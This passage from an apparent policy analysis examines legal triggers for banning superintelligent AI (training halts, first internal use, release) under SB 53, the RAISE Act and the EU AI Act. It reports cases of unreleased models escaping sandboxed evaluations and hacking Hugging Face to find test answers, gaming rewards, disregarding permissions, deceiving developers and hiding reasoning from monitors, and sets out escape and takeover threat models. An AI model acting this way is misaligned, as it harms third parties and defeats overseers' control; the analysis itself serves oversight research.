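Stopping proved technically easy. OpenAI has since built a "control room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. During its pause, it ran smaller experiments to check its safeguards before committing to the largest run, which is close to what a checkpoint law would require. The company said the security work came at "great cost" but gave no figure. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026) cites experts who put the computing cost of investigating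 the July attack at $4 million to $15 million. That is small compared with the cost of a frontier model, but it excludes delays and engineers' time. OpenAI also estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work being monitored.

The pauses are weaker evidence of whether developers would stop because of a test result. Most came only after the harm or the escape had happened. OpenAI's response to Astra is the best counterexample, because evaluation results prompted part of it, but reaching the threshold didn't end training. OpenAI restarted its large run on 28 August and announced four days later that Astra had met the Critical standard. Restarting was consistent with its policy, which calls for stronger safeguards at that level. A ban with the same threshold would have kept the run stopped.

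While OpenAI was pausing, Anthropic said that its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). By the end of August, Anthropic had disclosed pauses of its own to give it time to install live monitoring and strengthen its test environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). InfoCom reports that Anthropic later delayed the pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to security incidents.

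Each of these pauses had an expected end. A developer can bear a two-week delay if it expects to sell the model afterwards, but a ban might stop a run for years or permanently. OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. A legal duty that applied to every developer would ease competitive pressure within one country, though not between countries.

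### What happens to saved checkpoints

When a developer halts a run, the latest checkpoint is by design close to the forbidden level. At the invented rate of one doubling every half month, a model stopped at 25% of the limit would reach it with another month of training. A thief who obtained the checkpoint, or an employee who ignored the order, would have a model most of the way to superintelligence. The halt order therefore has to forbid further training from any saved copy, restrict staff use (discussed in later sections) and require strong protection against theft.

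Anthropic's rollback in February suggests a milder remedy than deleting everything. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from three days earlier, before the model had learned to game its rewards, and changed the training environments so that the model wouldn't learn to do so again. This works when the problem is a bad habit with an identifiable cause, but less well when the problem is general ability, because repeating the training from the earlier checkpoint would probably produce the same ability.

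The hardest choice is whether to delete the base model. OpenAI hopes to use the one behind the scrapped GPT‑6.1 Astra for further reinforcement learning, which makes commercial sense because pre-training is so expensive. If post-training had brought the example model to a ban's limit in May, deleting the May checkpoints would achieve little while the March base model survived, because the developer could repeat the post-training in two months. Deleting the base model as well would destroy most of the investment, which would give the company a strong reason to dispute test results or run weaker tests. A regulator might let the company keep the base model in a secure facility and require new permission for any further training.

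Besides leaving copies of its weights, a halted model may already have written training data or graded the answers of other models. OpenAI's guidelines recommend that developers be able to trace such uses so that they can remove the effects. Under a ban, records of these uses would show which other models had learned from the halted one and also needed testing.

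## Acting at first internal use: rules that reach unreleased models

A ban that takes effect at first internal use would forbid a developer to use a superintelligent model for the company's own work, even if nobody outside the company ever got access. This addresses two problems. A halted checkpoint is still dangerous if the company uses it, and a model that passed its tests during training may be more capable than its scores suggested.

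### The case for acting before release

Companies use their best models internally well before releasing them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. In May 2026, METR reported that companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. A ban on release would not cover a model while it was used internally before release, and it would never cover a model that the company kept for itself.

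When staff start using a finished model, testers can examine it, as they can at release. The developer still has the only copy, unless someone has stolen it, so an order to stop using the model can work. At release, officials may have very little time to act on the test results if the developer is about to publish the weights.

A company that may not sell a superintelligence can still profit by using it privately, so a ban on release alone leaves it a reason to finish the training run. Banning internal use too would remove much of that reason.

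Kwon and Casper add that a company's internal decisions affect what the public gets later. When a company uses its best model to write code and design experiments for the next one, it is partly deciding how fast AI improves, and nobody outside the company can examine that decision. They argue that the requirements for models on sale should also apply to comparable models used internally, since otherwise a company can avoid them by not selling its model.

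The weakness of this trigger is that it applies only after a superintelligence has been built. Even if nobody may use the system, a thief could steal it or an employee could switch it on. A law that relied on this trigger alone would let companies build the system and depend on them to keep it idle.

### Safeguards proposed for internal use

Most published proposals would allow internal use under certain conditions. In an Apollo Research report, Stix and colleagues recommend five safeguards. The developer would test an advanced system for scheming (pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate) and set up controls in case the tests missed something. A written policy would specify who may use the system and for what. A dedicated team and an oversight board would supervise internal use. The developer would share key facts about the system with selected outsiders, such as government agencies.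 It would also plan with the government for emergencies.

The usage policy and the board are the easiest of these to turn into a legal trigger, because each can produce a dated decision about who may use the system and for what work. An inspector can ask to see the record of that decision. The test for scheming is harder to build a rule on, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

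In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Acharya and Delaney (2025) are more concerned with thieves and saboteurs, including foreign governments. They doubt that the industry's current security could stop such attackers, and they want it to learn from the strict practices of nuclear and biological laboratories. They propose that the US government test more internal systems and give companies intelligence about threats. Their plan treats the government mainly as a partner in protecting the model, while a ban would also require the government to have the power to order the company to stop.

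Delaney and colleagues' later guide comes closer to a trigger. According to IAPS's summary, a developer should write a risk report whenever it starts using a "substantially more capable or riskier model" internally, and argue in it that this use is safe. The report can usually focus on the most capable or riskiest internal model. Information about insider threats would go mainly to regulators, in confidence. The report is in effect a safety case for internal use. It has the same weakness as the safety cases OpenAI proposes for training, because the developer decides when a model is "substantially" more capable and judges its own argument.

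Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI said that voluntary reports from companies "have proven insufficient", in a statement the institute published about an expert discussion of recent failures to contain AI agents. Arnold called for mandatory incident reports, a power to investigate and more visibility into internal use.

### California and New York

The two American states that regulate frontier models require some of this reporting. California's SB 53, reproduced as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, except when the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A developer therefore must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model.

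Separate duties cover internal use. A large frontier developer must publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It must also cover how the developer reviews its risk assessments before deploying a model or using it "extensively internally", a phrase the statute does not define.

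Every three months the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. Suppose the example developer sends them at the end of February, May, August and November. Its staff get access to the model in June, so the first summary covering this use arrives at the end of August, just before the September release. The developer may choose another "reasonable schedule" if it informs the office in writing.

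Incident reports are faster but narrow. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The July break-in at Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so a similar incident might not qualify unless the agents had deceived their developer.

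New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical provisions on internal use. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed an amendment with the final text on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The codified version takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

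Kwon and Casper identify a few differences between New York's law and California's. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days. It requires large developers to register with a state office and renew every two years, but it lacks California's whistleblower protections. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

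In both states, the duties on internal use apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Exempting developers with less revenue leaves a gap that matters a great deal for models nobody sells. New York originally used a test based on computing, but an amendment replaced it with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, which leaves $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

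A company funded by investors that kept its best model private could spend billions on training while earning almost no revenue. It would have to report incidents, but it wouldn't have to register in New York or give either state a summary of its internal risks. A revenue test makes sense in a law about products because it spares small firms, but in a law about internal use it exempts the kind of company that is hardest for outsiders to observe.

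### The disputed reach of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has no clause that clearly includes or excludes internal use, so lawyers have to infer whether it is covered from provisions written for products. Matteo Pistillo, who also co-wrote the Apollo report, sets out the arguments for and against coverage in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*.

Whether the Act reaches an unreleased model depends largely on whether the model is part of an AI system, meaning a model together with the software that lets people use it. Under Article 2(1), the Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system "into service" in the EU, which includes supplying a system "for own use". A developer that gives its staff in Paris an internal programming assistant has therefore probably put a system into service. Article 2(1) also covers organisations in the EU that use a system, and foreign companies when people in the EU use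 the system's output. If a company used a model in California to produce research and sent the research to colleagues in Dublin, the Act could apply even though nobody in Dublin used the model.

The duties that matter most here, such as testing for systemic risk, apply to general-purpose models. Article 2(1) covers these models only when a developer places them "on the market", and doesn't include putting them into service.

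Pistillo avoids this problem by citing Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble. It provides that when a developer builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". He points out that a model is of little use to staff until the company connects it to tools, data and permissions, which makes it part of a system. The model would therefore come under the Act when staff start using that system. Kwon and Casper agree that most general-purpose models in internal use would be covered this way.

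The opposing reading relies on the wording of the articles, which use "putting into service" for systems but not for models. The omission looks deliberate. Article 3(63), which defines general-purpose models, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could argue that an unreleased model helping its researchers is therefore not legally a general-purpose model. Pistillo would answer that the exclusion ends once the model is part of a working system, because it then counts as being on the market.

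Recital 97 also supports the other side. In a footnote, Pistillo quotes a sentence that exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for "purely internal processes", but only if those processes aren't essential for providing a product or service to third parties and don't affect people's rights. A company that relies on the model to build its next commercial product would struggle to meet these conditions, although it could say that the model merely speeds up work its staff could do anyway. A company that sells nothing would meet the conditions much more easily.

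The argument's reliance on a recital is also open to question. The EU's Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret the articles of a law but doesn't let them override the articles. Pistillo relies on this rule when he rejects a broad reading of Recital 109, and an opponent could say that using a recital to add models in internal use to Article 2(1) is just as much of an override. Pistillo's best reply is probably that, if models in internal use were outside the Act, it would cover an internal system built on a specialised, less capable model but not one built on the company's most powerful general-purpose model.

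The European Commission has leaned towards covering internal use. Pistillo notes that its non-binding guidelines on general-purpose models list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. This supports a broader argument that "placing on the market" includes any use in the developer's own business. Pistillo finds that argument less persuasive and worries that it would leave very little difference between placing on the market and putting into service. Recital 97 exempts some internal processes, so the Commission's example shows that internal use can count as placing on the market, but not how much of it does.

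### What counts as research in the EU

Two exceptions for research could still exempt an internal model from the Act. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and used solely for "scientific research and development". An AI laboratory might claim that everything it does qualifies. Pistillo thinks the exception is narrow, because Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products.

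To find the boundary, he looks at the EU's regulation on chemicals. There, scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance per year, while product research can run up to full-scale production. By analogy, Article 2(6) would exempt a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave to study the problem, but not a system that improves the training of the company's next product.

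Pistillo admits the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider does pure science on an enormous scale, and a basic discovery about learning may later become the foundation of a commercial model. The EU's data protection law, which he also mentions, does not refer to scale and describes scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded work.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it into service or on the market. In the example, this could cover work on the model until staff get access in June, though Pistillo says it is unclear whether the exemption extends to all of pre-training and post-training. The April checkpoint is harder to classify because engineers who use it to debug the rest of the training run are both developing the model, which Article 2(8) exempts, and using it for the company's work, which arguably brings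 it under the Act.

### Three gaps in the current rules

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these laws and in S. 2938. One is unclear scope, such as the undefined word "extensively" and the EU's disputed research exceptions.

Another problem is that the laws often assess a system at a single point, while internal systems keep changing. A company can train copies of one model for different jobs, so one assessed system may become several that nobody has assessed. The EU's Code of Practice partly addresses this, since giving a model more tools or more computing power when it runs can require an updated report. But a full reassessment depends on whether the developer has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its earlier safety argument no longer holds.

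The remaining gap is that officials often need the facts showing that a law applies before they can demand those facts. California and New York partly avoid this problem by requiring regular summaries, but neither requires the test results behind them or gives officials an independent way to check them. California's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical incidents. Kwon and Casper contrast these arrangements with nuclear power, where government inspectors work at the plant and see monitoring data in real time.

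They write that in the EU, developers must submit detailed reports on a model's abilities only when they place it on the market, so for an internal model, officials would mostly receive a general description of the company's safety process. This seems to conflict with their view that building a model into an internal system places it on the market. If that view is right, the detailed report should be due when staff start using the system.

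Better drafting could fix most of the scope problems, and more frequent tests would help with systems that change. The lack of information is the most serious problem for a ban, because a company that breaks the law in private has a strong incentive to leave the forbidden model out of its summaries.

### From duties to a ban

Neither the state laws nor the AI Act forbids developers from using a model because it is too capable. SB 53 could come close, since it requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. If a company promised in its framework never to use a model above a certain capability level, breaking that promise would break the law. But the company writes the framework and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Similarly, signatories to the EU's Code of Practice may continue to develop or use a model only if its systemic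 risks are acceptable, but they set the criteria themselves.

To turn these duties into a ban, legislators would have to set the forbidden level of ability in law and let someone outside the company decide whether a model has reached it. They would also have to choose what staff may do with a model before that decision is made. If staff may use it until officials object, the company benefits when officials don't know what the model can do. If the law instead forbids any use except testing until officials have cleared the model, a company that hides its test results can't lawfully use it. Requiring clearance is slower, but it suits a ban better because a single missed model could be superintelligent.

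The law would have to apply regardless of the company's revenue and whether it plans to sell anything. Registers would need to list models as well as companies, since New York's register will list the large developers but not the models they are running.

Ordinary penalties work badly against internal use. Kwon and Casper suggest fines that rise with revenue, a ban on releasing products until the company follows the rules on internal use, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent what their internal systems can do. A company with no revenue and no products has little to fear from the fines or the release ban. Personal liability would still deter its executives, but employees would need a safe way to report them.

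### Defining first internal use

No existing statute defines when internal use of a model begins, and the start isn't always clear, because use can overlap with testing and grow gradually. In its documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, which Pistillo quotes, Anthropic said it had deployed snapshots late in training for "provisional internal use and evaluation", with "increasingly broad uptake" over time.

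Suppose that in April a few engineers at the example company let a checkpoint debug the training run, in June all staff get access to the finished model, and in July the company lets the model start training runs without asking anyone. When a ban applies depends on what the law counts as use.

| Possible test of "use" | Date in the example | What an inspector would check | How a company might avoid it |
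|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 staff have access | June | User accounts | A few engineers run thousands of copies |
| The model works for hours without human approval | July | Logs of its actions | Staff approve everything without reading it |
| The model can change training code or start runs | April if it edits the code itself, otherwise July | Permission settings | Engineers type in the changes that it suggests |
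| The company relies on the model's output | April | The history of its code and decisions | It labels the output experimental |
| The computing spent on running the model exceeds an allowance | Depends on the allowance | Data-centre records | It moves the work to a smaller model trained on the large one's answers |

The number of staff using a model is easy to count but is a poor measure of risk, because one engineer directing a thousand copies may be more worrying than a hundred people testing the model in a sealed environment.

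A model's autonomy tracks the danger more closely. Stix and colleagues describe a range from models that help staff with their existing work to models that act as independent workers, and more autonomy tends to mean faster progress with less human oversight. But a limit on autonomy would apply late, because until July the example model could do nearly all the company's research as long as people nominally approved each step.

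Access to training systems is probably the best single test for a ban on superintelligence. Stix and colleagues distinguish permission to read, change or run the systems that train and oversee a model or its successors. Computers record such permissions, so the date is easy to establish, and a company can't give a model much of a role in building its successor without granting some of them. The test would miss a model that wrote all the code while engineers copied it into those systems, so the ban should also include a rule about relying on a model's output. It would also miss uses that have nothing to do with AI research, such as designing chemicals.

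Kwon and Casper write that tests based on what a system does are well targeted but hard for officials to verify, since they depend on companies' own reports. They suggest instead limiting the total computing a company may use to run a model before it has to comply. This limit is harder to game and restricts how long an unassessed model can operate, though the amount of computing doesn't track risk very closely.

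By a rough calculation, the limit would have to be a tiny fraction of the training compute. Assume that the example model has 10¹² active weights and needs about two operations per weight to write one token, which is a word or part of a word. Each token then takes 2 × 10¹² FLOP. A limit of 1% of the 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP used in training would allow 10¹² tokens. If each copy of the model writes 50 tokens a second, 1,000 copies could work around the clock for about 230 days, far longer than testing requires. A limit of 0.01% would allow 10¹⁰ tokens, enough for a thorough examination with 1,000 tasks, ten attempts at each and a million tokens per attempt. The same number of tokens would let the 1,000 copies work for just over two days. The lower limit would therefore allow testing and prevent months of work, but even two days may be too long for a superintelligence.

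### Where testing ends

Any definition of internal use needs an exception for testing, since officials can't judge a model that nobody has run. Under SB 53, giving outsiders access to a model isn't deployment if the main purpose is "developing or evaluating" it. Copying this exception into a ban on internal use would be a mistake, because it would exempt a model that helps develop itself by debugging its own training. An exception for evaluation alone would be safer. It could apply only when staff use the model's answers solely to judge the model, and not when they put its code into the company's systems.

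A law that exempted evaluations would not have applied to the OpenAI and Anthropic models that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, because they did so during security evaluations and were doing no work for the companies. The exemption should therefore depend on containment as well as purpose. A test would be exempt only if the model had no route to the internet or to the company's training systems, and any test that needed such access would require permission in advance. Containment can fail, and some of these models were supposed to be in isolated environments. But inspectors can check how a company has isolated a test more easily than why it is running one.

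### Withdrawing a model from staff

A ban at first internal use is credible only if companies can take a model away from people who have begun to rely on it. OpenAI has shown this is possible. On 20 July 2026 it disclosed that it had cut off its staff's access to the long-task model mentioned in the previous section.

This was easier than recalling a product, because staff use an internal model through the company's own systems, where managers can cut off all access at once, and no customer has a contract or a copy. It would be harder at a company where the model already writes most of the code and runs experiments overnight, because stopping it would stop much of the research. That is a reason to act when access begins instead of waiting until use becomes "extensive".

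OpenAI's case also supports an argument against a strict ban, because limited use by staff revealed failures that the company's tests had missed. A law that forbade all internal use would rule out this source of evidence, even for models that turn out to be harmless. Officials could instead license a short trial with few users, complete logs and no access to training systems. A trial would make sense for a model that officials believe is well below the forbidden level and want to understand better. It would be reckless for a model that might already have passed that level, since the first sign of failure could come too late to cut off access.

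Suspending a model doesn't undo its work, since code it wrote may still be running. OpenAI suspended its model voluntarily, which doesn't show how a company would respond if an official ordered it to stop using its best model permanently. An order under a ban would have to cover the model's weights, the agents already at work and the permissions they held, and require an audit of whatever the model had changed.

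## What an unreleased model can do before any release rule applies

Supporters of a release trigger believe most of the danger from an AI model begins when outsiders get access to it, but supporters of earlier triggers believe a model can do serious harm while its developer still has the only copy. Both sides used to argue mainly from analogy. There is now some evidence, because in 2026 unreleased models broke into other organisations' computers, but none of those models was superintelligent.

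### Harm without a release

On 17 January 2025, METR argued that powerful AI models need scrutiny before release, because a company that merely possesses one, or uses it privately, can endanger people who never bought anything. It contrasted AI with cars and toys, which companies test for hazards before sale because the main danger is to the buyer. METR wants rules for the most powerful models similar to those for dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which require researchers to take strict precautions long before anyone sells a product.

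The simplest route to harm is theft. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without the filters the developer puts on its products, even if the developer never meant to release it. Stolen research secrets would let the thief train a similar model. The example model could be stolen as early as the end of January, when the developer saves the first checkpoint, although an early checkpoint may not be worth stealing.

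Employees can also misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons as soon as they have access to it. They often have a less restricted version than customers get.

The model itself may act against its developer's wishes. METR's examples are an AI agent that sabotages research, copies its own weights to outside computers, or wins human supporters by persuasion or coercion. METR warns that some of this could happen during training, before anyone has started using the model.

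METR also worries that a company could gain immense power in secret. Even if the company means no harm, secrecy leaves the public unprepared. For example, people are easier to fool with a shocking fake photograph if they don't know that AI can produce photorealistic images of anything.

A release rule does not prevent misuse by staff, theft of the weights, or misbehaviour by the model during training. A rule on internal use could prevent much of the misuse by staff, but only rules that apply before or during training address the other two. METR considers training the hardest step to undo because thieves can take the weights even if nobody uses the model.

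In their Apollo Research report, Stix and colleagues describe a longer chain of events. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so the company's best use for a very capable model is to automate their work. The first company to do this pulls further ahead and then has less reason to sell the model to anyone who might catch up. If the model is secretly pursuing its own goals, it can gain increasing access to the company's resources while it helps build its successors. If the model is obedient, the company may still accumulate so much power unnoticed that it threatens democratic institutions.

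That scenario assumes that models speed up research a great deal and that outsiders don't notice. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know little about internal use, which supports the second assumption but makes the first hard to test.

METR argues only that a release rule isn't enough. It says testing before release is probably necessary, because testing can prevent many harms by outsiders. It also concedes that keeping a model secret gives some protection, since thieves don't know what there is to steal.

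### How long models stay unreleased

The longer a company uses a model before releasing it, the more use a release rule fails to cover. Published figures for this period range from a few weeks to six months, but several of the most capable models of 2026 have no release date.

| Model | What is known about the time before release | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Available inside OpenAI for six months | Released in 2023 |
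| Claude Opus 4.6 | Staff used snapshots from late in training | Released in 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | In internal use for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it | Announced in 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | In use across OpenAI "weeks before launch" | Released from 3 September 2026 |
| OpenAI's Internal Model 1 | In training by May or June 2026 | Never meant for release; deactivated after the July break-in |
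| GPT-6.1 Astra | Ready for pre-release tests by September 2026 | Release cancelled |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Produced results published on 6 October 2026 | Still unreleased in late November |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's own launch material, which doesn't give the number of weeks. OpenAI publicly discussed the model's hacking ability on 7 August, so the model existed at least 27 days before its release.

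METR's two-month average is the closest figure to a typical interval before release, but it is a poor guide to what would happen under a ban. Past intervals were short partly because companies wanted to sell their models. If the law banned the release of a superintelligence but let its developer use it, the interval would never end.

This already seems to be changing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources. According to unwire.hk's summary, *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), both companies are discussing whether to keep their most capable models for internal use or open them only for particular purposes, such as scientific research. Neither has announced a decision. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" (IBTimes UK,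 *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*).

A company can also get a lot of work out of a model in two months, because it can run many copies around the clock. A thousand copies running for 60 days would work 1.44 million hours. Scher and colleagues estimated that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff between them, who at 1,800 hours a year each would work about 1.5 million hours in the same two months. If a model worked as fast and as well as a good researcher, a thousand copies could therefore do about as much work as all of those staff. Current models don't meet that condition on long projects, but a superintelligence would by definition.

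### What unreleased models did in 2026

The most serious known case is the break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models' agents got out, compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems, and then attacked Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to Internal Model 1, a research model that the company never intended to release. GPT‑5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI called Internal Model 1 "pre-release" when it first disclosed its role on 21 July, then clarified a week later that it had never planned to release the model. If a law covered only models that developers meant to release, whether it applied to Internal Model 1 would therefore have depended on what OpenAI said about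 its intentions.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the agents ran code on 41 production servers at Hugging Face, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, doing much of this within 13 hours. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems. They also got into a few accounts on other services. OpenAI said the events did not affect its customers' data. The attack did not improve the agents' scores on the test.

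OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. An internal team saw a model reach the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, about eight weeks after the first sign, which is as long as METR's average gap between internal and public models.

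Much of this comes from OpenAI, but outsiders checked part of it. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They looked mainly at the week from 7 to 13 July, so outsiders know less about the warning signs in May and June.

A defender of release rules could say that this incident was a badly contained test and that the remedy is better containment. OpenAI's follow-up supports this view. When OpenAI repeated the evaluation with the software and instructions that surround a model in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

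But those protections already existed in some form, and OpenAI had not applied them to these evaluations. It had deliberately reduced the safeguards to measure how well the models could hack. An unreleased model can therefore be more dangerous than the same model after release. This is a strong argument for imposing duties before release, but a weaker one for banning the model outright, since good containment might have prevented the harm.

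Containment failed again on 20 September, when a research model in training at OpenAI got past its network restrictions less than four weeks after the company had described its improved isolation. The model reached an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India, and OpenAI paused its most capable models. The known consequences were much smaller than in July, but the timing matters more for a ban. Because the model was still in training, neither a rule on release nor a rule on internal use that exempted training would have covered the incident.

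*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that another experimental OpenAI model accessed an Australian health system's database. According to the Anadolu Agency, Claude models had also broken into outside organisations during Anthropic's security tests, and at least one of those models was internal.

GPT‑6.1 Astra is a more encouraging case, because OpenAI found before the model reached customers that it was dishonest and disregarded permissions in tests. OpenAI cancelled the October release (Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*). A release rule that required such tests would have worked here.

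A release rule would not have settled what OpenAI may do with the model now. The company hopes to continue training from the same base model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said it sets a particularly high standard for models released to users, which implies that a model that fails that standard may still be acceptable for some internal uses. OpenAI says that for GPT‑6 Astra it introduced encrypted checkpoints, monitoring of everything the model did, and an alignment evaluation that could block internal use, but the company itself decides what counts as passing.

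Unreleased models have also done impressive legitimate work. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs that a computer can check line by line, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to help produce a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The mathematician has presented the proof, but other mathematicians may not have accepted it.

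These results suggest that the best private models are well ahead of the public ones, at least in mathematics. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* relays the claim that the companies' unreleased models are also far more capable in science, cybersecurity and AI research. That claim comes from anonymous employees, and mathematics is unusually easy to train models on because a computer can often check the answers.

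The same employees described models that leave out parts of their reasoning or give misleading explanations that satisfy the people monitoring them. If this is common, it weakens the most reassuring finding from July, that monitoring the models' reasoning would have caught the attack early. Some of the employees think the problem can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

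### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Stix and colleagues' scenario depends on models that speed up work on their successors, and current models clearly do some of this already. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model whose training other models played a significant role in supervising. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic wrote that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these percentages.

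Claude's share of the work does not measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% instantly, the other 74% took as long as before, and the tasks had to be done one after another, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The actual speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because its share may consist of the easier tasks.

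Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when such help would become self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if the company added no more researchers or chips. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given ability takes half as much training compute. Let *R* be research effort, which counts people, experiments and AI researchers together, and let *C* be the capability of the models. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

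return to research × (% change in *R* per 1% change in *C*) × (% change in *C* per 1% change in *A*) > 1

The return to research is how fast *A* grows relative to *R*, and it falls as good ideas become harder to find. The product describes a loop in which better models add research effort, which yields better algorithms, which in turn yield better models.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A 15% gain in efficiency adds about one point. They calculate that the loop sustains itself if each additional point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. For example, if the return to research is about 1, one point brings 15% more research, which brings 15% better algorithms, which bring another point.

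They roughly estimate that the actual gain has been 9% per point since coding agents launched, so the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet. But the gain has been rising, and they don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

The effect can still be large when the result is below the threshold. At 9%, each point leads to roughly 0.6 of another, which leads to 0.36 of another, and so on, for a total of about 1.4 extra points for every point that comes from other sources. At 12%, the total would be about 3.5. On these numbers, AI could multiply the progress that people and chips produce several times over without setting off an explosion.

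The threshold is also uncertain enough that the conclusion could reverse. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that overall training efficiency improves 3.5-fold or 10-fold a year. If their 15% threshold reflects roughly the lower rate, and research effort has grown just as fast either way, the higher rate would make the return to research about 1.8 times as large. The threshold would then fall to roughly 8%, slightly below their estimate of the current gain.

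The 9% is no more reliable, because it relies on engineers' own reports of their productivity gains. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, while the figure in Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview is about 4 times. Code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic rose about eightfold between 2024 and mid-2026, but merging more code doesn't necessarily lead to more discoveries.

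Another way to estimate the gain is from what companies spend. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the gain equals the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor that older studies put between 0.15 and 0.3. A 15% gain would then require companies to spend at least half their research budget on running AI researchers, and a 9% gain would require at least 30%. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the actual share.

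The computing needed for experiments may be the main bottleneck. In 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model. The thousand copies imagined earlier would soon run short of chips. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that models might become very good at improving AI on benchmarks without becoming much better at other valuable work. A company's unreleased models could then improve quickly but be less dangerous than their test scores suggest.

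The visible speed of AI progress is an unreliable sign of whether that progress is self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the same feedback and finds that progress can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate, and that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification. It also finds that companies that share improvements can be self-amplifying as a group even if no single company is. An official who watched one company for a sudden jump could therefore miss the start of self-amplification. If progress did accelerate without additional chips, a compute cap would also be much less effective.

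### Harm seen and harm projected

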